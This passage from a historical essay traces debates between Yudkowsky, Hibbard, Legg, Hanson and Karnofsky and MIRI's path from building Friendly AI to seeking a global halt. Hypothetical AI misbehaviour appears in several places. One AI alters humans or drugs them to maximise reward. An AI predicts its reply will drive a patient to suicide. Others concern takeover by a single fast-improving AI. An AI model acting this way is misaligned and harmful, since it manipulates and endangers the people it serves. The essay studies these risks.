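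In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that his design would have failed because the AI would get the most reward by altering humans to make them easier to satisfy. He called this the true error and said it made the argument about smiley faces moot. He did not credit Yudkowsky with finding it. But in 2003, just before mentioning the mannequins, Yudkowsky had complained that "euphoride", evidently an imaginary drug, would satisfy the machine too, and drugging people is one way of altering them. Yudkowsky had therefore been right about the most important failure nine years earlier, and Hibbard had dismissed the point along with the mannequins.

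Hibbard and Yudkowsky never agreed about politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called it a fundamental error to leave out the political process. Yudkowsky replied that democracy does not make anyone infallible, and that if he were in the habit of proposing regulations, he would ban Hibbard's architecture. Hibbard said that banning its kind of learning would ensure safety by "eliminating intelligence", and that everyone would have to choose between trusting their elected representatives and trusting the institute. He has continued to address the political side of the problem. *The Reductionist Apocalypse* lists a 2023 article, rejected by the New York Times and the Guardian, arguing that AI on the internet should be transparent.

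### Legg and the race

Shane Legg agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger but disagreed about what to do. In September 2008, Yudkowsky wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he had decided not to build anything until he knew it was safe. Legg replied in the comments that this plan was risky for two reasons. He argued that anyone working on safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss something important, and that making an AGI safe would take longer than making one, so whoever did the safety work first was unlikely to finish first. The institute was one small group among many, and it had chosen a harder problem and allowed itself fewer methods than the others.

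Most AI researchers he spoke to thought worrying about AGI safety was "nuts", even those who expected superintelligence within a few decades. He therefore expected that whoever built AGI first would have ignored safety. He preferred a machine that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would, and summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 95% chance of finishing before the cautious team. If the cautious team raises the chance that its own AI turns out well from 50% to 100%, the overall chance of a good outcome rises by 2.5 percentage points (0.05 × 50). If it instead persuades the rival to take more care, and this raises the chance that the rival's AI turns out well from 1% to 10%, the overall chance rises by about 8.5 points (0.95 × 9). On Legg's assumptions, a safety researcher does the most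 good by helping the leading team or by taking the lead. In 2009 he suggested that the institute should back several promising AGI teams, drop the ones that failed, and concentrate on safety once one of them made serious progress.

Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI would be a particular kind of AGI, so a team could not add safety later, and that the need for safety ruled out large parts of the space of possible designs. He had worked out a few of the basic problems himself, and other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He believed that nobody could see the problem clearly while worrying about how much time was left. If there turned out to be too little time to solve it, that was "Too bad." Legg's plan helps only if some care is better than none. If all designs short of a full solution fail equally, no amount of advice would raise the rival's chance to 10%.

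Other readers proposed compromises. One argued that a team that knew its plan had even a 1% chance of success already had a Friendly AI design of a sort, and should use it if disaster was otherwise almost certain. Another thought the institute should do safety research for as long as it could still beat its competitors, and then start building. Goertzel also commented that he was glad people were working on theory, because they would be well placed to guide the next steps if a practical project like OpenCog made the breakthrough.

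Yudkowsky had little faith in that arrangement. In a conversation about the institute's strategy that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, he said he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He said the project would have to have worked with a very high level of concern "from the ground up". Legg was concerned. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reports that Legg ended a London talk in October 2009 with a slide titled "the Halloween Scenario", about how things might stand in the early 2020s. In 2010, Legg co-founded DeepMind to build AGI.

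### Hanson and the sudden jump

Hanson disputed a premise that Yudkowsky held both when he wanted to hasten superintelligence and after he began warning of its risks, that an AI would very quickly surpass everything else. The plan of 2000 called for a seed AI in the institute's own building to surpass the human race in days. In 2008 Yudkowsky still expected an AI to leap far ahead within weeks or hours. If he was wrong about that, a small team could not have saved the world with its AI and would probably not have destroyed it by accident.

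Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the point in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson thought their main disagreement was over how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance at less than 1%, and thought that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

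Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret and plans to reveal itself only when it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had seen the future more clearly than almost anyone, and he had years to exploit it. But his team did not become dramatically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones to work well, and that the small ones usually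 come from a large community of makers and users.

He drew a similar lesson from economic history. At most three bursts of mutual improvement had much changed the world's growth rate, and he treated the arrival of humans, farming and industry as comparable events. The first farmers and the first industrialists did not pull as far ahead of everyone else as earlier winners had, mainly, he thought, because information had begun to leak more easily between groups. He expected AI to raise growth enormously, but across a whole economy of machines and their owners. He therefore thought that anyone who feared a single competitor would dominate should encourage shared standards and leaks of information.

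Yudkowsky thought farming and industry were the wrong comparison and used the origin of life instead. For nine billion years, nothing in the universe built on earlier successes. A star that burned longer did not pass that trait on to other stars. Then a molecule appeared that copied itself with occasional errors, and some of the errors made better copiers. Nobody could have foreseen squirrels by extending the earlier trends, though someone who understood copying and selection might have had a chance. Yudkowsky thought an AI that improves its own intelligence would be a change of the same order. He thought Engelbart failed because better tools did not do enough to help people make still better ones.

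Hanson replied that anyone comparing one event with another has to choose which details to leave out. He preferred the concepts that economists use to study growth and innovation, because they had proved useful in many different cases. Yudkowsky had worked out most of his concepts himself, and few other people had tried them.

Neither man had much evidence. Hanson's series contained only three events, and he put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. The origin of life shows that a sharp break with the past is possible, but it doesn't show whether AI will be another.

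The debate also produced some smaller predictions, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored them about fifteen years later. ("Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for the sudden jump.)

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a vast hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, so far |
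| Could different AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, once designs became standard | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one AI help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Would clever algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

The score put Hanson slightly ahead, and the questions he won bear more directly on whether AI will make a sudden jump. One type of neural network, the transformer, now handles language, speech and images, so an improvement to it can spread through the whole field. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. But the rapid progress after 2012 depended on computing power for training, which doubled about every six months. These are reasons to doubt that an AI in somebody's basement will overtake the world before anyone notices. Yudkowsky has claimed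 that events have fit his views better than Hanson's.

Hanson had expected copies of human brains to arrive in two to six decades, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his views as less relevant now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has since become the best-known defender of gradual progress, and his argument does not depend on brain copies.

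By 2026 several very large companies were advancing at roughly the same pace, much as Hanson's view would suggest. But AI systems had also become good at programming, the skill they need to improve themselves. The evidence so far covers only the approach to human-level AI, while Yudkowsky's prediction was mostly about what happens after that. Goertzel, who did not change his mind, also expects a leap at that point.

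### The premise that separated them

Yudkowsky's case for stopping rested on the danger of a powerful AI with bad goals and on the assumption that nobody would get a second chance. Most of the others expected one. Goertzel planned to learn from early AGIs, Hibbard proposed a machine that would keep updating its idea of happiness, and Hanson expected an economy in which no single mistake would decide everything. Kurzweil expected people to change along with the machines. Legg came closest to Yudkowsky's view, since he thought the first powerful AGI was probably the one that mattered, but he believed an imperfect attempt at safety could still improve the odds.

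| | Could one AI suddenly pull far ahead? | Would its goals be fatal by default? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Yes | No | Build it as fast as possible |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Solve safety before building |
| Goertzel, 2010 | Possibly, but only after human-level AGI | Unproven | Build early AGIs and study them |
| Kurzweil | No, progress would be steady | No | Merge with the machines |
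| Hibbard, 2001–2003 | One or a few minds would dominate | Probably, without regulation | Train AI to value human happiness, and make that the law |
| Legg, 2008 | The first powerful AGI would probably decide the outcome | Almost certainly, if its builders ignored safety | Make the first one as safe as possible |
| Hanson, 2008 | Less than a 1% chance | A worry mainly if one AI dominates | Share information and standards, and have some people work on friendliness |

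## 2004–2013: the institute's mission, money and new name

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and some "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers with a book on rationality, by which he meant the practice of forming accurate beliefs and acting sensibly on them. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. Over the next nine years the institute gained wealthy donors, a popular annual conference and a new name. Yudkowsky already believed that an AI built without a theory of safety would probably kill everyone, but the institute took years to reflect this in its stated purpose.

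### The mission on the tax forms

Yudkowsky reached his conclusion about the risk around 2003, and the purpose on the institute's tax filings, to create a Friendly AI, did not change until 2007. People usually date the institute's turn to risk to 2005, perhaps because it was taking its warning to new audiences that year. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also lists talks that year on AI and existential risk at Stanford, at a life-extension conference and at the Terasem Foundation. Yudkowsky was writing for Bostrom's book on global catastrophes at about the same time.

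| Filings for | What the institute meant to build | What else it meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Foster a research community working on AGI and on Friendly AI |
| 2010–2012 | "the theory and particulars" of a safe self-improving AI | Foster a community working on safe AGI, and improve the chance of "humanity surviving future technological advances" |
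| From 2013 | A superintelligence, but only "as necessary" | Do research, raise awareness and advise people, so that superintelligence has a positive impact |

The 2007 wording committed the institute to building an AGI and to encouraging others who worked on AGI, whether or not they worked on safety. This seems inconsistent with Yudkowsky's rule that he would not proceed until he knew it was safe. Goertzel was the institute's research director at the time. In 2010, the year he gave up that title, the institute changed its goal from building an AGI to developing a theory, limited its encouragement to people working on safe AGI, and added the mission's first mention of human survival. These changes are larger than any in the records for 2005.

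The tax filings lagged behind the staff's thinking, however. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) gives the mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". Almost the same wording appeared on the tax form for 2013, but the forms for 2011 and 2012 still had the text from 2010.

### Thiel's money

In *SIAI—An Examination*, Brandon Reinhart (2011) reviewed the institute's tax filings as an outsider deciding whether to donate. He had expected many small donors but found that a few large ones supplied most of the money. The filings are inconsistent about whether the institute began 2006 with about $95,000 or about $165,000. Either way, Thiel's offer to match up to $100,000 in gifts, which ran from December 2005 to February 2006, was large for the institute. Donors gave enough to secure the full match, and Thiel joined the board of advisers just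 before the fundraiser closed.

Thiel backed a larger challenge in May 2007, with $400,000 in matching funds. He put up half, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) relayed the announcement that the money would pay for long-term research to develop such systems. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* reprinted another part of the appeal, about confronting "the opportunity and the risk" of powerful AI. Reinhart's figures for 2007 include $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell.

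Thiel and his foundation eventually gave the institute more than $1.6 million, but their gifts are poor evidence that he shared Yudkowsky's fears. In December 2010 he invited wealthy people in Silicon Valley to an evening for eight unusual causes and offered to match their gifts. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* lists the Singularity Institute alongside the Seasteading Institute, the X Prize Foundation and Singularity University, a school Kurzweil had helped start in 2008 to promote new technology. Most of these groups wanted technology to advance faster.

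### The Singularity Summits

Kurzweil and Thiel also helped the institute start the Singularity Summit, which first met at Stanford on 13 May 2006 and took place every year until 2012. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began to sell tickets and accept sponsors. By 2010 the event made a profit. In 2011 the institute said the summit usually drew about 1,000 people, and it listed past speakers including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Stephen Wolfram, and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook.

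The Summit's organisers put enthusiasts and worriers on the same programme. The 2008 Summit had the subtitle "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership". At the 2009 Summit in New York, Yudkowsky spoke about "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", while Goertzel described a path to beneficial AGI through virtual pets and robot children. Anna Salamon, one of the institute's researchers, spoke on how to shape an intelligence explosion. Many other speakers talked about whatever interested them. Joshua Fox, who wrote *The Singularity Wars*, thought the Summit was "always off-topic" for the institute. He saw it as a way to show that the institute was serious by getting "geek heroes" to appear, even if they didn't endorse its views.

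The institute had little need to settle its differences with Kurzweil while both could use the word "Singularity". It named him to its board of directors in 2007. A commenter on Fox's essay who had looked through the board's minutes reported that Kurzweil spent most of his time on the board unaware that he was on it, because of a misunderstanding with Emerson.

The Summit brought in money and press coverage, and some speakers, including Omohundro and the philosopher David Chalmers, went on to work on the institute's subject. But the programme did not make clear what the institute believed. In notes of a February 2011 conversation with the institute (Open Philanthropy, 2011), a sceptical visitor from the charity evaluator GiveWell remarked that many impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed the mission.

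### Why LessWrong found better recruits

Yudkowsky wrote much of the material for his planned rationality book as posts on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog Hanson had started in November 2006. In February 2009 he used those posts to start a new site, LessWrong, and by April he had finished the long series that readers call the Sequences. The institute soon described the site as a "key venue" for recruitment. Many people in its new Visiting Fellows programme had first heard of the institute there. By August 2011 LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in over two dozen places.

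The institute used a site about clear thinking to find AI researchers because, as a commenter on Fox's essay explained, its writing about technology had not attracted enough people who could think about the future "in non-crazy ways". Yudkowsky therefore gathered people who cared about good reasoning first, and the institute returned to AI once there were enough of them. In his 2006 chapter, he wrote that most people misjudged AI because they put themselves in the machine's place without noticing. Readers who had practised catching their own errors might therefore be easier to convince. Fox had doubted that the institute needed to start with rationality, since he had come across its website himself in 2005, but he came to agree that the rationality writing "did a much better job".

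In February 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long story in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 first came to it through the story.

All this took time from the problem the institute existed to solve. In its 2011 plan, the institute looked forward to when Yudkowsky would finish his rationality books "and return to Friendly AI research". A less obvious drawback was that people who learned to reason from Yudkowsky's essays were more likely than others to find his reasoning about AI persuasive, so their agreement added little evidence that he was right.

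### Karnofsky's critique

In June 2010 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, wrote on its blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", but that the institute was not a strong choice for donations (GiveWell, 2010). He talked to the institute's staff in February 2011, and in May and June he had a long exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype who had become one of the institute's main donors. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first call. GiveWell (2011) published the exchange, in which Tallinn defended the Summit as a place to spread the institute's ideas.

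In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, Karnofsky argued that if people accepted the institute's position, it would "increase rather than decrease" the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute designs an AI with a Friendly goal, writes a proof that it believes is airtight, has 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the proof, and then switches the AI on. He put the chance of a disaster at more than 90%. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later discover that the proof is wrong or that they defined security wrongly. Cryptographers have had decades to learn from such mistakes, but the institute would have one attempt. The AI might also have a good goal but a faulty picture of the world, and nobody would notice the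 fault until the AI had already changed a great deal.

Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He thought an AI might work if its builders had proved that its goals would stay the same when it changed itself, but certainly would not work without that proof. He considered choosing the right thing to prove to be most of the job. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 careful experts would fail, and wrote that what people want is complicated but not infinitely so.

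Neither man had much evidence for his number. But Karnofsky's example shows a tension in Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky had stopped building because confident designers overlook fatal mistakes, yet his plan would still eventually require designers confident enough to start the machine.

### Tool AI

Karnofsky thought there was a safer way to build powerful AI, and that the institute had overlooked it. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. If the driver doesn't like it, the driver picks another. He described the difference between such a *tool* and an *agent* as a difference in the second of two steps:

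1. Both programs calculate which action A would do most to increase some quantity P, given the data they have.
2. The tool shows the user A, its likely consequences and some alternatives. The agent carries out A.

He argued that nearly all software could run as a tool, so people should expect the same of AGI. A tool would have no goal to serve by deceiving anyone. It could help researchers understand AI safety well enough to make all the earlier theory obsolete, and they could use it to test a goal before giving it to an agent. He also considered several replies. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. If it could improve itself, programmers could make it stop after a fixed number of rounds and output a better tool.

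Yudkowsky focused on the word "shows". Google Maps can display a route because people understand routes. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its full reason for the move was a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence that will cure cancer, no human can check the claim by reading the sequence. The programmers would have to tell the AI what counts as a good explanation, and it would then search for whatever scored best. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers, accurately, that the patient will certainly die soon. It has predicted that the patient will commit suicide on reading this, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

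The example does not quite refute Karnofsky, because an AI that chooses its words for their effect on the reader is already an agent by his definition. A real tool would work out the best treatment without considering how its report might affect the reader. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that somebody has to specify this difference mathematically for a machine whose reasoning people can't follow. He thought this was work for the kind of specialist the institute wanted to train. He also denied that the idea of a tool AI was so obvious that the institute should have discussed it already. Good, Vinge and Marvin Minsky had all thought about the problem without proposing it. Much software also acts without human approval, such as the systems that adjust a car's fuel mixture and the trading programs that buy shares within microseconds.

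Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, added that agents are more useful than tools, so people have a reason to build them. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument and answered that anyone reckless enough to launch an agent for power would not slow down to use the institute's theory.

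Whether the institute raised the risk depends on which builders would listen to it. Suppose that an agent is fatal 99% of the time without a theory of Friendliness and 90% of the time with one, and that starting with a tool is fatal 50% of the time. The theory would lower the risk by nine percentage points if a builder was going to launch an agent anyway, but the institute would raise it by 40 points if it persuaded a builder to launch a Friendly agent instead of starting with a tool. Karnofsky expected the institute to have no influence on builders already set on launching an agent, and perhaps some on those who would otherwise start with a tool. He thought its work would most likely have no effect at all.

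Finally, he objected that the institute's scenario required too many things to happen together, including a sudden jump to general intelligence. Ordinary programs might first change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Programmers also tend to judge software's intelligence by whether it does what they want, so Friendliness might come with intelligence.

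Muehlhauser replied that the case for concern did not require a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks because they are easy to copy and modify, but that they might not do what people like. There were ways to improve the odds that they would, some of which would take a long time. This argument was broader than those in Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 and his debate with Hanson, which depended on one AI racing ahead. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a reader asked why governments could not ban dangerous research. Muehlhauser answered that nobody could enforce a worldwide ban. He said that nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track, whereas AI research needs "a few computers". He added that inspectors could not recognise dangerous code before anybody had written some, and that the military and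 commercial incentives were huge.

### Was the institute up to it?

Karnofsky had just as many doubts about the institute's people. He saw few publications for the size of the staff and no clear goals that donors could use to measure progress. The institute's supporters believed they were unusually rational, but he thought they had done little to justify that belief. He had enjoyed the Sequences, but compared them to good essays about basketball, which do not prove that their author can play. He also thought supporters were too quick to blame critics' reasoning when those critics rejected the institute's arguments.

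He was not impressed by its famous supporters either. From their speeches at the Summits, he judged that Thiel wanted faster innovation and that Kurzweil expected openness and strong institutions to provide safety. He suspected that both supported the institute because of the Summit or a general interest in ambitious technology.

In November 2009 Amy Willey Labenz, an intern, discovered that someone had been stealing from the institute. The loss was $118,803, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky thought the theft showed a serious failure in hiring or financial controls. Yudkowsky said the board had reported the crime even though it expected donors to punish the institute for doing so, partly because it owed donors honesty and partly because embezzlers often move from one charity to the next when nobody prosecutes. He also said he had never claimed to be good at managing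 people, which was why he kept trying to get others to do it.

Muehlhauser, who had read a draft of the critique, agreed with much of what it said about the institute's past competence. In a comment under Karnofsky's post he wrote that the institute was "undergoing comprehensive changes". He explained that it had spent its time building a movement because it could not yet afford a research team, which would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians. Karnofsky still advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money aside for some future organisation. But he thought the cause itself was promising. GiveWell's project for exploring such causes grew into Open Philanthropy, which MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* now lists among the institute's largest donors.

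### Selling the Summit and the name

The institute was already planning to narrow its work before the critique. Its 2011 plan proposed a separate organisation to teach rationality, and the Center for Applied Rationality took over that job in 2012. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit. According to Fox, the sale included the "Singularity" brand. He praised the two organisations for settling the matter with money when others might have fought over it. Yudkowsky called what the university did "technoyay".

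MIRI announced its new name on 30 January 2013. It had agreed to the change as part of the sale, to avoid confusion between the Singularity Institute and Singularity University. It chose the new name after market research in which researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. The institute also liked that "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" reflected its "shifting priorities toward more technical research". Fox saw another advantage in dropping two awkward terms, "Singularity" and "artificial intelligence". The second had been an embarrassing phrase in the software industry since the field's disappointments of the early 1990s. But he thought the new name might be too broad, since it would suit any AI laboratory, including one rushing to build machine intelligence.

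The institute's work did change. A notice for the new MIRI website described the change as a move from "movement-building" to technical research, and in April the institute said it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. Michael Anissimov, who had handled its publicity, left in January. The first of a series of research workshops had taken place in November 2012, before the sale. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and two others spent the week working on how a mind can reason about its own reasoning.

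They were working on the problem that Yudkowsky had described in 2005, of an AI that proves each new version of itself will keep its goals. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb gets in the way. It applies to any formal system strong enough to describe its own proofs:

1. An AI wants to replace itself with a successor that uses the same axioms. It must first be sure that whatever the successor proves is true.
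2. Since the axioms are the same, this amounts to trusting every proof in its own system.
3. Löb showed that if such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can already prove P.
4. A system that trusted all its own proofs in this way could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

The workshop participants showed that a system could avoid some related paradoxes by giving statements probabilities instead of calling them true or false. They hoped a similar approach would get around Löb's theorem, but had not yet tried it. Their work was a long way from a finished AI, though the problem matters most to people who expect an AI to rewrite itself and want to build one that can do so safely.

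The new name therefore marks a change in the staff's work more than in their beliefs. They had expected superintelligence to be enormously powerful since the beginning, and had thought it dangerous by default for about ten years. The institute said in the announcement that its mission "remains the same". It gave up its partnership with people who welcomed the Singularity, which it could do because it now had supporters of its own.

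The institute had not given up the idea of building a superintelligence. The last item in its 2013 mission was to implement one, "as necessary", with "humane, stable goals". On its face this is closer to the founders' ambition than the 2010 text, which covered only theory and "particulars". But in 2000 Yudkowsky had wanted to build the machine as soon as he could, and now the institute would do it only if it had to. The mission included no explanation of what would make it necessary or who would decide. The same clause appears in the tax filing for 2018, according to copies on the website Civic Intelligence.

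## 2013–2026: from building safe AI to asking for a halt

The promise to build a superintelligence "as necessary" was a compromise between Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, who disagreed about who should build it. Muehlhauser explained in a note to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that they had agreed on the wording when they revised the bylaws. Yudkowsky usually spoke of the institute itself, or a close equivalent, creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less confident that the institute should try, and he hoped it would never have to. He admitted that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of building one first. But he worried that the world's elites would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, and that humanity would then have to gamble on machines it had little reason to trust.

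Yudkowsky was blunter in October 2013, when the two men discussed strategy with Karnofsky, Amodei and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he did not expect civilisation to solve the problem on its own, "so our mission: just go do it". He said the AI did not have to come from "MIRI's basement", but its builders would need to be far more worried than anyone then working on AI.

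Muehlhauser's post also gave a rough argument for the institute's research. Nick Beckstead, whose doctoral dissertation was about the importance of the far future, suggested a way to formalise it, without necessarily endorsing it:

1. To a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence unfolds than on anything else.
3. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes it unfold better.
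4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do that.
5. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of doing Friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser thought step 4 was the most dubious and least explored. Over the next ten years, MIRI kept the first three steps but lost confidence in the fourth.

### Mathematics

MIRI published its first technical agenda in 2014. According to the part quoted in a forum notice, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a reliable AI benefits people only if its goals match their interests. Nobody can easily specify what "beneficial" means, so designers need a way to make an AI that reliably learns what to value. MIRI thought that early theoretical work would make such an AI easier to design later.

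Much of the work was on what MIRI calls *embedded agency*. Textbook models usually put the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world. It has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other.

MIRI's best-known result from these years, *logical induction*, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so the reasoner can give a mathematical statement only a probability of 0 or 1. But someone who has not calculated the millionth digit of π ought to put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. With logical induction, a reasoner could arrive at sensible figures like this and improve them by thinking for longer. The method had no practical use, and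 Soares, MIRI's executive director from 2015, did not claim otherwise. He valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign such probabilities.

At the 2013 meeting, the visitors had asked whether safety needed this much theory. Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe to put a neural network into a Friendly AI if Google had built one that could see as well as a person. Yudkowsky was mostly content to use such a component if it only supplied beliefs about the world. He was nervous about components that chose actions, and especially about any that could rewrite the AI, because one bad rewrite might permanently change its purpose.

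Steinhardt asked why statistical tests could not provide enough assurance. Yudkowsky replied that he would trust them for items drawn at random from a barrel. After 1,000 good items, the next one is very unlikely to be bad. But he argued that a superintelligence is different because it can do things that were impossible in every earlier test. He doubted that testing could give anyone even 90% confidence. Steinhardt thought a system so poor at coping with change would not work well in the first place.

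Both men were talking about a machine with separate parts. The most capable AIs of the following decade were large neural networks, and nobody could identify the part that held a network's goals. This made Yudkowsky's worry more serious, but it also ruled out his remedy of being strict about some parts and relaxed about others.

### Unpublished research

Engineers train a neural network by *gradient descent*. They measure its error, calculate which small change to each of its internal numbers would reduce the error, make those changes, and repeat the process many times. Nobody writes the resulting program. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares compared this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans came to want things that had merely been correlated with passing on genes, and they now eat ice cream and use birth control. A network trained to do one thing might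 likewise pursue something else. Yudkowsky had made the same point with a hypothetical example about smiley faces, whereas the evolution example actually happened.

Soares and his colleagues therefore wanted to replace gradient descent with a method whose workings people could understand from the start. MIRI (2017) had told donors that it was beginning to explore new research directions alongside the mathematics. Its engineers wrote software to test the researchers' intuitions. Soares called the purpose "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

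The institute had also lowered its technical target. It hoped to learn how to make an AI perform limited tasks safely, which should be easier than making it carry out humanity's extrapolated volition. Such an AI might do just enough to end the period in which somebody else's AI could kill everyone. In 2018 the staff still considered their overall goal "difficult, but possible" and expected somebody to build a very powerful machine.

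In the same update, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless there was a specific reason to release them. He used two examples from mathematics to explain the danger of publishing. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower limit to show how large the error could be. This makes calculations safer but not faster. Probability theory helped people discover programs that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it can't do so itself. Soares argued that MIRI should spread its ideas widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but that ideas like probability theory might help others build dangerous AI sooner. He didn't think anyone could tell in advance which kind MIRI's would be.

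Soares's researchers had also begun to shy away from ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they said they thought more freely in closed meetings. Writing papers also took time, and Soares believed that "haste is essential". He wanted to understand AI before somebody else built it, whereas Yudkowsky in 2000 had been rushing to build one himself.

Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Outsiders could hardly help him decide, since they had not seen the work. Progress was also too slow for the time he thought was left.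 Some staff kept trying to rescue the research, and others left.

The research did not fail for lack of money. In 2020 MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million, nearly fourteen times its 2009 budget, and received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone. In the discussion of a later fundraiser by MIRI (2025), an employee, giving a personal opinion, called the unsuccessful research push "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced essentially nothing. The employee considered the earlier mathematical work a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

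In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai accepted that MIRI dropped its plan to build Friendly AI mainly because of new evidence about how hard the technical problem was, but he argued that people could have seen it was a bad plan without that evidence. The discussion includes objections that would apply even if the mathematics had gone well. A small project would have to rely on its own theory of morality, its leading members might gain the power to change the world, and everyone else would bear a risk that most of them did not want. One reply was that any such project would have these problems, and that if it waited for the whole world to agree, somebody else would build the AI first.

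### From a technical solution to a treaty

In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he posted what purported to be MIRI's new strategy, "Death with Dignity". In it he said survival was unattainable and proposed helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. Because he posted it on April Fools' Day, readers were unsure how much of it was a joke, but the pessimism matched what he had written the year before.

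Yudkowsky first reached a mass audience with a concrete proposal for stopping AI in March 2023, in an article in TIME. In 2000 he had wanted his supporters to evade regulation, but he now called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, under an agreement that governments would enforce, if necessary with an airstrike on an illegal data centre.

The institute then adopted much the same policy. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) announced that its top priority was now to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Public communication would support that aim, and research would probably come third. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, gave two reasons for the change:

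- **MIRI had less hope of a technical solution.** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that AI could become lethal with few further discoveries. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher expecting it to take 52.
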